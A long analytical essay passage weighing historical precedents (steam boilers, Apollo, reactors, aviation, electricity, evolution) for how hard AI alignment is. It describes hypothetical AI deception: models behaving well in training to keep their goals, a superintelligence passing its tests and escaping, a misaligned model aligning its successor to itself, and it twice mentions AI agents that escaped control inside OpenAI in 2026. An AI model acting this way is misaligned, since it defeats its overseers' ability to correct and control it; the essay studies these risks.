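Several readers objected. One pointed out that this definition covers only bad reasoning, so someone who uses reference classes well isn't playing reference class tennis. But Karnofsky had said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how best to do "reference class tennis" and how useful it could be, which makes no sense if the term refers to a mistake. This reader had liked the phrase as a retort and resolved to use it less. Another said that Yudkowsky was playing too, since he had put AI in the class of things best understood through their details. Someone replied that this was like calling atheism a religion.

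The objection about the definition is a good one. Rival reference classes exist for almost every question, including whether John Smith will live another year, so their existence can't discredit a forecast. Discouraging argument is bad manners, but it doesn't make the forecast any better or worse. Whether the past cases are good evidence can be judged only by comparing how they differ from the present one.

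Events have since favoured Yudkowsky in the argument about tools. The AI agents that escaped control inside OpenAI in 2026 took actions themselves, whereas a route planner only displays a route for its user.

### Testing the similarity rule

Yudkowsky later restated that comparison as a rule. If a new case differs from the examples in a class more than those examples differ from one another, anyone who reasons from them is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view. He added that in every experiment where the outside view did well, people were predicting a new case of the same kind as the past ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping from previous years'.

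The rule works well in easy cases. Kahneman's textbook team differed from other curriculum teams no more than those teams differed from each other, so the other teams' record was a proper reference class. Steam boilers are not a proper reference class for a superintelligence, because it clearly differs from them more than they differ from each other.

Taken literally, though, the rule makes a mixed class easier to join than a uniform one. Suppose a single number could describe each case, and a class has members at 0, 1 and 2. They differ from one another by 1.3 on average. A new case at 6 differs from them by 5 on average, so it fails. If the class gains a fourth member at 20, its members differ from one another by about 10 on average. The new case now differs from them by only 7.25 on average, so it passes, even though it is no closer to the original members. Hanson's class is very mixed,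 and AI may well differ from the industrial revolution less than the industrial revolution differs from the first animal brains. Yudkowsky's proviso that the members should form a natural group guards against this, but people disagree about which groups are natural.

The rule also depends on which differences count. Boilers, airliners and nuclear reactors come from different centuries and run on different fuels, and a superintelligence might not stand out if compared with them on a long list of such features. But unlike the others, it might be able to recognise a test. Someone who gives that ability more weight than the type of fuel has already made a judgement about what makes a safety programme work. The rule can't replace that judgement, but it does force people to make it openly.

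Another reader thought that the rule separated things that differ only in degree. Even a forecast of Christmas shopping assumes that this year resembles earlier ones, and the forecaster must choose whether to count the last ten years, all of adulthood, or childhood too. The reader granted that this choice was much easier than any about AI. That concession matters because a large difference of degree can still make a forecast worthless. Nobody in these exchanges could say how quickly accuracy falls as cases grow less alike.

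Hanson proposed collecting a history of past controversies, recording which kinds of argument each side had used, and checking statistically which kinds had tended to be right. Yudkowsky expected such a study to show that outside views did worse relative to weak inside views as the new case became less like the old ones. He also thought the study could go wrong in several ways. Famous disputes would include too many real breaks with the past, because the obvious cases never became disputes. Defenders of the outside view could choose a reference class after the event and claim the best predictions as their own, while defenders of the inside view could pick out the one person in a crowd who happened to be right. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to state in advance what they expected to find.

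### A term that covered too much

By 2021, people no longer meant the same thing by "outside view", which complicated the argument further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, listed the things he had heard people call by that name, including reference classes, trends, expert opinion, corrections for bias, averages of several methods, and a feeling that a claim sounds too weird to be true. He put one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive on both this list and his list of inside views. He reckoned that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

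Kokotajlo objected that experiments had supported forecasts from reference classes, but people were now citing that evidence to support hunches. He proposed that everyone stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they were using. Someone who says "reference class" instead can be asked which class they mean and why it is the best one. Yudkowsky worried that people would simply relabel their existing methods as reference class forecasting, and Kokotajlo agreed that much of what went by that name was really analogy.

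One commenter defended the term "outside view", saying that in their experience speakers usually made clear what they meant by it. The commenter thought the real problem was talk of "the" outside view, as if each question had only one. The commenter also thought the success of forecasters in geopolitical tournaments was slight evidence against the charge of reference-class tennis, since those forecasters also face many possible reference classes for every question.

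The same commenter gave an example of a neglected outside view. Some people had argued that AI had recently reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the computing power of insect brains, so human-level intelligence should arrive when computers match the human brain. But capable people had made similar claims before. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that AI and computers had both recently reached insect level, and Bostrom wrote in 1998 that they had done so in the 1970s. A forecaster could therefore set aside the details of the argument and ask how well experts judge which animal an AI resembles.

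This class fits Yudkowsky's rule better than Hanson's class does, because its members and the new case are all researchers' judgements about AI systems. Like the budget overruns that Kahneman and Tversky recommended using, they measure human error, which has changed less than the technology. Such a class can discredit a bad argument for expecting advanced AI soon, but it can't show when advanced AI will come or whether it will be safe.

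### Probabilities without a class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should give no weight to published probabilities of human extinction from AI, because no reference class can support them. They conceded that the difference between these and other forecasts is "a matter of degree, not kind". A coin toss is very like earlier tosses. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but a forecaster could class it with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from treaties. Extinction from AI has much weaker precedents. Candidates for its reference class include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths,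 but Narayanan and Kapoor held that none of them helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster who lacks a reference class might be able to use a theory instead. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. There is no comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle AI.

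The remaining option is to trust people with good forecasting records, but Narayanan and Kapoor see a reference class problem here too. Someone who has predicted many elections correctly earns no special trust when predicting that aliens will land. A forecaster's record also reveals almost nothing about whether they overestimate very small risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one reports it exactly and the other never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better, we would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. A person who habitually reports one-in-a-million risks as 1% could therefore keep an excellent record for life.

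A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, argued in a published reply that everyone who discusses these risks has some probability in mind, including people who call the risk negligible, and that numbers are clearer than words like "negligible". Numbers can also record how opinion changes. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a success for probabilities, but invasions have many precedents, and troops on a border are a familiar sign of one.

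The reply's own example is a better argument for its case. An imagined sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if a cyberattack by AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in a thousand chance of extinction afterwards is already one in a hundred thousand, ten times the sceptic's stated total. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" each time. Stating opinions as numbers lets other people check whether they are consistent, even when the numbers aren't based on any data.

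But consistent opinions can still be wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor were asking what justifies a government in restricting people's freedom based on a probability estimate. They are right that no reference class now available provides such an estimate. The risk could still be large, though, and past cases could still be relevant to it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has argued that a range of reference classes is informative even when no single one is right. A government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide whether to permit the training of a superintelligence, and either decision implies a view of the risk.

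### The manager whose project is different

The best argument for reference classes is the record of people who reject them. Kahneman's colleagues heard how badly similar teams had fared and carried on. Managers of late software projects had reasons to think theirs would be on time. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this uniqueness bias, the tendency of planners and managers to see their own decisions as one of a kind. In a sample of 219 projects, they found that those seen by their managers as more unique performed worse, and the association was statistically significant.

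The finding has two possible explanations. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' interpretation is that managers who think their project is unique may ignore lessons from others and do worse as a result. But some projects really are unusual and may be harder for that reason, in which case a manager who says nobody has done anything like this before is accurately warning of trouble. Under either explanation, a project whose leaders call it unprecedented has a worse outlook than average.

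The claim that a project is unique is weak evidence on its own, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose that 5% of projects truly depart from the record of their class and their managers always say so, but 80% of the other managers say so too. Then of every 100 projects, 5 are different and claim to be, while 76 are ordinary and claim to be different. A listener who hears the claim should raise the chance that it is true from 5% to about 6%. These figures are invented, but the chance will stay low whenever nearly everyone makes the claim. A specific reason that ordinary projects can't also give could raise it a good deal. For example, any project can claim to have better programmers, but ordinary projects can't say that the thing they are building may know when it is being tested.

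Both sides in the alignment debate claim that AI differs from every earlier technology. Pessimists say that no earlier technology could outthink the people in charge of it. Optimists say that no earlier technology could help with research into its own safety, and Leike's plan to hand alignment research to AI relies on this difference. Both claims are specific, and either one, if true, would make past technologies a poor reference class for AI, but the first would make AI more dangerous than the record suggests and the second would make it safer. Someone who accepts one as an exception to the record and dismisses the other as an excuse needs an argument about how AI systems work, since the record gives no basis for choosing between them.

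A software architect who joined the argument in 2008 described how people in that trade estimate unfamiliar work. They split a job into parts until each part resembles something they have built before, then estimate those parts from experience. When a part resembles nothing they have built and can't be split further, they take the gut estimate of their most experienced people and roughly double it. Alignment has plenty of familiar parts, such as research teams with deadlines and companies in a hurry. The unfamiliar part is getting a system to do what its overseers intend when it is more capable than they are, and doubling a guess about that helps only if the guess was already close.

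## Steam engines, Apollo, nuclear reactors and other technical precedents

The best-known attempt to say how hard the unfamiliar part of alignment might be is Chris Olah's scale, which compares it to other problems. The scale's five marks are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP and impossible. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, are largely enough. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed. In pessimistic scenarios, people can't control a system much more capable than themselves, so they must not build one. Anthropic did not choose between these scenarios, but warned that a pessimistic one might look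 optimistic until very powerful AI arrived.

Evan Hubinger built *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* around Olah's scale of difficulty. He wrote that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is either trivial or as hard as the steam engine, and he doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks it could still turn out to be as hard as Apollo, because there is little evidence to rule that out. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P vs NP, though he thinks it could be close.

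He worries about the harder marks mainly because of a kind of training that companies had barely begun when he wrote. In early 2024 he had listed three ways a model might acquire bad goals and estimated the chance that each would become a catastrophic problem. The first was learning to predict text, which he put at 5–10% and has since cut to 1–5%. The second, at 10–15%, was that later training by reward would bring out a misaligned character, one of the many characters a model can imitate. Developers had met such characters by late 2025, but only ones that were easy to spot. He gave his highest figure, 20–25%, to long training on tasks such as running a company, where gaining money and influence earns reward whatever the model ultimately wants. A model with goals of its own might then behave well in training so that nobody changes them.

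### Two readings of the steam engine

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), Michael Dickens disputes Hubinger's confidence. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, failed to fix its faults and gave up, and later inventors made the design practical. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. It had no brakes, since no earlier steam machine had needed them, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine doing Cugnot's job in 1765, with only pumps to learn from, if any design mistake would be fatal. He doubts anyone would get everything right.

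Dickens describes two ways in which everyone could die even if alignment is no harder than this. In one, a company finds and fixes the faults of a model slightly too weak to be dangerous, then scales it up to superintelligence. Its methods fail on the new model. Some tinkering would fix them, but the new model is clever enough to pass the tests that exposed the old model's faults, and it escapes before anyone can tinker. In the other, the company knows how to align the system but skips the work because a competitor is close behind. Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

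Hubinger and Dickens both rely on the history of steam engines. Hubinger uses the fact that engineers could see what was wrong with an engine and fix it, while Dickens uses the fact that they often had to break one to learn what was wrong.

Several readers thought that Dickens had misunderstood the scale. They argued that if a superintelligence can evade its tests and nobody gets a second attempt, then alignment is harder than the steam engine and belongs further along the scale. Hubinger's wording supports them, because he put alignment at the easy end only if the faults are easy to detect. Another reader pointed out that "as difficult as the steam engine" could mean either that the safety problems are similar or that solving them takes the same total effort. This reader had always assumed the second meaning and suggested hours of work as a crude replacement for the labels. If the scale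 measures effort, Dickens's objection still holds, since a problem can take little work and still allow only one attempt.

*How hard a problem is alignment* tried to work out what the difficulty scale means by estimating the labour behind its marks, which include steam engines, Apollo and P vs NP. For steam engines it counted only the work on safety, since engines ran quite effectively for a long time while still exploding. Its rough figures, which come from an AI model, suggest that P vs NP has so far taken far less labour than Apollo and may need no more in total than steam safety did, so on these figures the marks are not in order of effort. The essay concludes that the scale measures work as far as Apollo, and beyond that it measures the need for a new idea that money can't reliably buy.

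The two meanings call for different policies. Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, or 40% of OpenAI's valuation when the essay appeared, so an Apollo-sized problem would justify much more spending on alignment. If alignment is like P vs NP, the only rational course, according to the essay, is to enforce a pause before anyone builds AI as capable as people.

According to the essay, alignment is probably not like P vs NP. Safety work in most fields means adding precautions and patching holes until the result is safe enough, and AI safety will probably resemble air safety more than cryptography. But the essay also acknowledges that some essential field of knowledge may be missing, as thermodynamics once was for steam engines. One reader of Hubinger's post thought alignment was much harder than P vs NP, which at least has a possible line of attack, though its creator says it might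 take a century. Another reader compared alignment to protein folding, which many people had thought out of reach until the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Someone replied that alignment has no comparable score to train on. Researchers can compare a protein's predicted shape with its measured one, but they have no measurement of whether a superintelligence is aligned.

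### What happened to the boilers

Boiler explosions killed far more people than runaway steam carriages like Cugnot's, which had no brakes. The essay points out that the basic safety requirement can be stated in one sentence: never let the pressure get high enough to burst the boiler. By about 1870, engineers had safety valves and understood much of thermodynamics, and inspectors had been at work for about a decade, but the essay estimates that at least three quarters of the detailed safety work remained.

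In the United States, Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers going home from prison camps. The captain had chosen a quick patch for a leaking boiler because a proper repair would have taken days and lost him the passengers. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote detailed boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states later adopted. The essay's date of about 1900 for reasonable safety is therefore a little early.

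Steam vehicles had a similar history. The scientist Mary Ward became the first person to die in a motor accident when she fell from a steam carriage her cousin had built, according to UCLA's *Red flags, autonomous system safety and the importance of looking back*. Hydraulic brakes and safety glass arrived in the early 1900s, and crash tests in the 1920s.

This record supports Hubinger on the technical side, since ordinary engineering, with help from a new branch of physics, fixed the problem. It supports Dickens on nearly everything else. The rules came after the deaths, often by decades, and the *Sultana* is close to his story of the company that skips work it knows how to do, since people in 1865 already knew that a leaking boiler was dangerous. If alignment is as easy as steam safety, whether companies do the work, and whether governments make them, could matter more than how hard the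 work is. The record can't test Dickens's other story, because people could still build better boilers after every explosion.

### Reactors, probes, hackers and alchemists

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected a darker set of precedents in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* explains that their argument depends on a gap between "before" an AI is strong enough to kill everyone or resist people's attempts to control it and "after" it can do both. Developers have to work out their methods before the gap and rely on them after it. Each of the book's engineering precedents illustrates a reason this is hard.

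One precedent is the space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't physically reach after launch. Although the relevant physics was centuries old, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported thrust in pounds and the navigators read the figures as newtons. But engineers can sometimes repair a probe from Earth. In 2024 they restored Voyager 1, some 15 billion miles away, by moving its software off a failed memory chip. That worked because a probe runs whatever instructions it receives, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might refuse a correction.

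Nuclear reactors show how narrow the margin for control can be. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and in a steady reactor each split leads on average to exactly one more. Most of the neutrons emerge at once, but in uranium fuel about 0.65% emerge later, some nearly a minute later. As long as the chain reaction can't sustain itself without these late neutrons, its power changes over seconds or minutes, which is slow enough for operators to control. If the reaction strengthens by more than about 0.65%, it can sustain itself without them, and its power can multiply many times within a second. When operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button in 1986, the graphite-tipped control rods briefly sped up the reaction as they went in.

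Yudkowsky and Soares fear something similar from AI systems that improve themselves. Reactor physicists know their margin, but nobody has an equivalent of the 0.65% figure for AI. If AI has such a threshold, not knowing where it lies makes AI the worse case, but the comparison can't establish that the threshold exists.

Computer security adds an adversary. A program can process a million ordinary files correctly and still give control of the machine to someone who sends a file designed to break it, because attackers look for cases the designers never considered. Alignment will be at least as hard as security if a superintelligence wants to get around its restrictions, but there is no attacker if training doesn't give it that wish. In a reply to Hubinger below the post, Adrià Garriga-Alonso bets that models trained to let people correct their goals will do so. The record of computer security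 can't settle that bet, because security work takes the existence of attackers as given.

Alchemy illustrates what it is like to work without a sound theory. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the book's website, describes hypothetical alchemists in the year 1100 with half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold. None of the plans had a chance, even though there were several. Physicists can now turn tiny amounts of lead into gold, using knowledge that no alchemist had. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the alchemists' position with their plans for alignment.

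The book likens optimistic AI researchers to alchemists proclaiming grand philosophical principles. Collier disputes this picture of alchemists in her review, *More Was Possible*. She says that real early modern alchemical texts are painfully specific, and that Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy much as he wrote about physics. She is right that the researchers' tone is poor evidence against them. But her correction offers little comfort, because it means that careful people with detailed laboratory notes can also be nowhere near a solution.

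A larger problem with choosing alchemy is that everyone knows it failed. A critic of the Wright brothers could have made the same comparison in 1900, when aeronautics had little reliable theory and experimenters had died trying to fly. An immature field may be hopeless or a few years from success, and comparing it only with fields that failed can't show which.

The same page uses a recent disaster to argue that warning signs don't help people who can't interpret them. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. When people doubted the carbon-fibre hull, the company pointed to the sensors that monitored it. In January 2018 its director of marine operations warned that the design was unsafe and that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and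 the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company made several more deep dives, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that OceanGate lacked a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, but that submarine engineering was mature enough for outside experts to guess the technical problems in advance. OceanGate's *Titan* therefore supports the lesson of the *Sultana*, that people in a hurry ignore warnings, more than a claim about missing theory. They expect AI to be worse, because even if people could go back to the week before an AI catastrophe, experts still would not know what the AI had been thinking.

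### Ten differences from a nuclear weapon

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that any of these precedents fits well. *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another page on the book's website, answers its own title with "Yes" and lists ten ways in which superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons:

- Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, don't copy themselves, don't improve themselves and don't make their own plans.
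- Physicists understand them well enough to calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it.
- Most realistic nuclear wars would leave some people alive to rebuild.
- Companies backed by venture capital are not multiplying the world's stockpile by ten every year, and making one weapon doesn't let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later.
- Physicists agree that the weapons kill people, and world leaders, who could die in a nuclear war themselves, work hard to avoid one.

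The page also gives two ways in which alignment could be easier than nuclear engineering. People can ask AI to help, and they could in principle choose a great deal about how an AI works, whereas they can't choose the physics of a reactor. It discounts the first because an AI would already have to be very capable and well aligned to help much, and the second because nobody understands AI well enough to make those choices.

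The page concludes that there are analogies, "but they only apply in narrow ways". This concession answers the charge that the page treats AI as just another reactor, but it also limits what the precedents can prove. A probe, a reactor and a hacked computer each show one way a project can go wrong, and together they suggest what to look for. They don't show how often projects with such difficulties fail, and many probes have reached their destinations. The last two items on the list are mostly about how people behave, so governments could change them without any progress in alignment, which is why the nuclear comparison comes up so often in policy debates.

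The book also says that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised or ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. Shariatmadari (2025) replies in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that history is equally full of predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population disaster to the Y2K bug. Yudkowsky himself once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

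### Bridges and aircraft

Optimists prefer analogies to technologies that became safe through repeated failure. "If a bridge falls, we incorporate learnings into the next one," Garriga-Alonso wrote in his reply to Hubinger. He thought the same applied to AI. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, developers learned what not to do next time. He also expected each aligned model to help people check the next, only slightly more capable one.

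Hubinger agreed that no single new model is likely to be able to take over the world directly. He worries that a misaligned model will help design its successor and align that successor with itself rather than with people. The fault would then pass from model to model, becoming harder to catch each time. Bridges don't have this problem, because a faulty bridge doesn't help design the next one.

He also expects the gap between one model and the next to keep widening, because capabilities grow exponentially. Other commenters replied that this depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete had grown exponentially, but an index of many benchmark scores had risen linearly. Nobody knows which measure better tracks the difficulty of supervising a more capable system, and the dispute about bridges depends on the answer.

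In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued for borrowing from engineers. He wrote that adopting the safety practices common in other professional fields would be enough, and that rejecting them was among the dumbest mistakes very smart people had made. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a belated answer to Achiam, remarks that almost nobody in the field was saying that the most important task was to write a proper specification, a document that sets out what a system must do. Engineers can write down the loads a bridge must carry, but it is much harder to write down what it would mean for a superintelligence to do what people intend.

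Aviation has the most impressive safety record of the technologies that optimists cite. According to The Conversation's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation*, about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, but the risk of dying on a US airline over the five years before the article was almost zero. For decades designers used a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which they built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flew it until it crashed, fixed it and flew it again. Braman's *History of System Safety* (2018) explains that this was not good enough for systems that had to be safe the first time, so engineers developed methods for designing safety in from the start. Flight Safety Australia's *100 things that make safer skies* says that nuclear power and the oil and gas industry also can't rely on learning from accidents, because a single one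 can be catastrophic.

These methods are relevant to Dickens's thought experiment because they show that engineers facing his condition look for hazards in advance and design against them. But, as Braman says, they did so by applying lessons from accidents that investigators had already studied. A company building the first superintelligence could study the failures of weaker models, and would have to hope that those failures were similar enough to those of a superintelligence.

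### Kites and a wind tunnel

The Wright brothers faced a version of the same difficulty, since a mistake in the air could kill the person testing the machine. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* presents them as a model of careful invention. Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glider flights before he lost control, fell and broke his neck. The Wrights concluded that control was the main problem and worked on it for years before adding a motor. Wilbur Wright reasoned that if a machine was under proper control, a motor failure would lead only to a slow descent. The brothers sometimes flew their gliders as kites from the ground. When they went up themselves, they stayed low and flew over sand.

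The Wright brothers could not rely on theory, because the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. Hackaday's *The Wright Flyer* (2017) describes how they also began with a simple kite and added only a few features at a time, testing each and discarding some. Samuel Langley had more money and a head start, but he put power before control, and his last aircraft crashed into the Potomac.

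Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the Wrights almost as easily as the optimists do. The brothers refused to add power until they had solved control, which is close to what people who want to pause AI ask for. The AI companies have built increasingly powerful systems while still working on control, so in this respect they look more like Langley. But the Wrights also show that people can make progress on control without a sound theory, as long as they can find informative tests that don't kill anyone.

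Hubinger's research plan includes something like wind-tunnel testing, in which researchers deliberately train a "model organism", an AI with a known fault, and then check whether their methods can detect and remove the fault. He suspects that the best evidence for the safety of a training method will eventually come from such tests. One reader of his post compared this approach to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs. A more basic difficulty is that aeronautical engineers can predict the forces on a full-sized wing from those on a small model, but nobody has a comparable rule for predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from a weaker model's.

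The two sides mainly disagree about whether lessons from survivable mistakes apply to unsurvivable ones. In a discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant granted that the two situations differ but said the difference might not matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is a fair objection to anyone who argues only that superintelligence will be new. But moving a machine to Australia doesn't change anything it depends on, whereas a system that becomes able to escape human control might benefit from behaving differently, and it might be able to tell when it had gained that ability.

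The Wrights also had the advantage that everyone understands the danger of falling. Early X-ray technicians, by contrast, calibrated their machines with their bare hands, and many later needed amputations. Even with the Wrights' care, flying was not safe. Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration for the US Army, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. The Roots of Progress argues that experts in each field have to judge how careful to be, and does not claim that the Wrights' method would carry over to AI.

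Collier thinks the claim that people get only one try assumes AI will jump suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability, an assumption the book hardly defends. She argues that continuous progress, even if fast, would give people more than one try. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent quite a while there. Yudkowsky has answered that his arguments don't require a sudden jump. Dickens's story doesn't require one either, since a modest increase in ability could be enough if it let the model pass its tests.

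*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further than Collier, claiming that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detecting misbehaviour matters more than preventing it. If this is right, bridges and aircraft are good precedents, because trial and error can continue after the first serious failure. But past bridge failures cannot show that humanity would survive an unaligned superintelligence.

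### Electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor avoid most of this dispute by choosing a different kind of precedent, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people remain in control of the technology and that its effects arrive as fast as institutions can absorb it. A normal technology can still be important, since electricity changed almost everything.

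Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is how slowly electricity changed factories. For almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in 1882, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners at first put electric motors into buildings designed around a central steam engine, and the large gains came only when they rearranged the whole factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They regard deceptive behaviour by AI as an engineering problem for developers to deal with before and after release.

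Electricity is a good precedent for how long businesses take to reorganise around a new technology. It is a weaker one for alignment, because its effects depended on people choosing to adopt it, while a system that escapes its developer can act without anyone adopting it. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 could hack other companies before any business had reorganised to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better monitoring and tighter limits on access could have stopped them, which may be true. But that argument depends on how well those tools work against capable AI, and the history of electricity provides no evidence about that.

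### The precedents side by side

| Precedent | Could people survive a failure? | Was there an adversary? | Did theory come first? | How long did safety take? | Who cites it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes, except those nearby | No | No | About 200 years | Hubinger: a manageable problem; Dickens: still deadly if there is only one attempt |
| Apollo | Yes, though three astronauts died | No | Mostly | It never became routine; six of seven landing attempts succeeded | Olah: a mark for very hard problems |
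| P vs NP | Yes | No | Theory is the whole task | Still unsolved after 55 years | Olah: the last mark before impossible |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes, at great local cost | No | Mostly | Decades, with a major accident as late as 2011 | Yudkowsky and Soares: narrow margins |
| Space probes | Yes, but the probe is lost | No | Yes | Probes still fail | Yudkowsky and Soares: no repairs out of reach |
| Computer security | Usually | Yes | Partly | Not achieved | Yudkowsky and Soares: someone searches for the flaw |
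| Alchemy | Yes | No | No | It never worked | Yudkowsky and Soares: plans without a sound theory |
| Bridges | Yes, except those on them | No | No | Centuries | Garriga-Alonso: each failure improves the next design |
| Aviation | Yes, except those aboard | Rarely | Partly, and some of it was wrong | Most of a century | The Roots of Progress: control before power |
| Electricity | Yes | No | Largely | Decades | Narayanan and Kapoor: slow spread under human control |

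Pessimists expect superintelligence to combine a failure that nobody survives, an adversary more capable than its makers and the lack of a reliable theory. No row in the table has all three. Computer security has the adversary, but companies recover from most attacks. Space probes can be impossible to repair, but they have no adversary and their designers understand the physics. Pessimists therefore have to combine difficulties from several precedents, and the claim that these will all occur together rests on an argument about how AI works, not on the historical record. The optimists' precedents are limited too, because people survived every failure in them, so they don't include the kind of failure that pessimists expect.

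The precedents are much more consistent in how long safety took. Every technology in the table that became reasonably safe took decades or longer to do so, including those that optimists cite. Someone who expects alignment to progress as aviation safety did should therefore worry if superintelligence is only a few years away, unless AI can speed up safety work as much as Jan Leike hopes.

Theory matters less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, at least where people can recover from failure. Engineers made boilers and bridges much safer without starting from a sound theory. Nuclear reactors had accidents even though their designers had a good one. The case for theory is strongest where trial and error is impossible, so its strength for superintelligence depends on whether people can survive early failures.

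None of these technologies could acquire goals that its makers did not intend. Boilers and aircraft have no goals, and attackers in computer security already have theirs before they encounter the system. Pessimists turn to evolution for a case in which a process shaped minds that ended up wanting something other than what the process selected for.

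## Evolution, animal breeding and the arrival of humans

Pessimists draw two arguments from biology. People often treat them as one, but someone can accept either and reject the other. The evolution argument is about the goals an AI will have. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet those descendants now use contraception, so training may also produce AI systems with goals that nobody intended. The displaced-species argument is about what happens when one kind of creature is far more capable than another. People took over most of the planet from animals that were stronger and faster, so a superintelligence might take it over from people.

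### From sugar to sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares make the evolution argument in a chapter of their 2025 book called "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of their examples is sucralose, an artificial sweetener. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Natural selection spreads the genes that leave the most copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness.
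2. No early human knew about genes. Selection could only spread preferences that tended to go with leaving copies. People who liked sweet things ate fruit and honey, got more energy and raised more children.
3. While nearly everything sweet contained energy, a taste for sweetness and a need for energy led to the same behaviour.
4. People later learned to make things that had never existed. Sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness but supplies almost no energy, which was the benefit that made the taste spread.
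5. Developers train an AI with gradient descent, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, its weights, to improve its score. Any inner drives that produce good scores can survive this, whether or not anybody intended them.
6. A much more capable AI will have options that it never had in training, and it may satisfy its drives in ways that no longer help people.

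On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares made the same point with Oreos and Doritos. People's liking for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily until they could manufacture snacks, which turned a small mismatch between what they liked and what was healthy into a large one.

The book also claims that nobody could predict the details. Aliens studying early humans might have worked out that people would like fat, sugar and salt, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description as well as ice cream does. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares the task to predicting a person's behaviour from their DNA, and adds that engineers know even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

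Sucralose is an odd example. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out, people in rich countries eat so much sugar that it damages their health and fertility, so a calorie-free sweetener helps them reproduce. People also haven't developed a boundless appetite for sucralose. Contraception illustrates the argument better, because people use it specifically to avoid having children.

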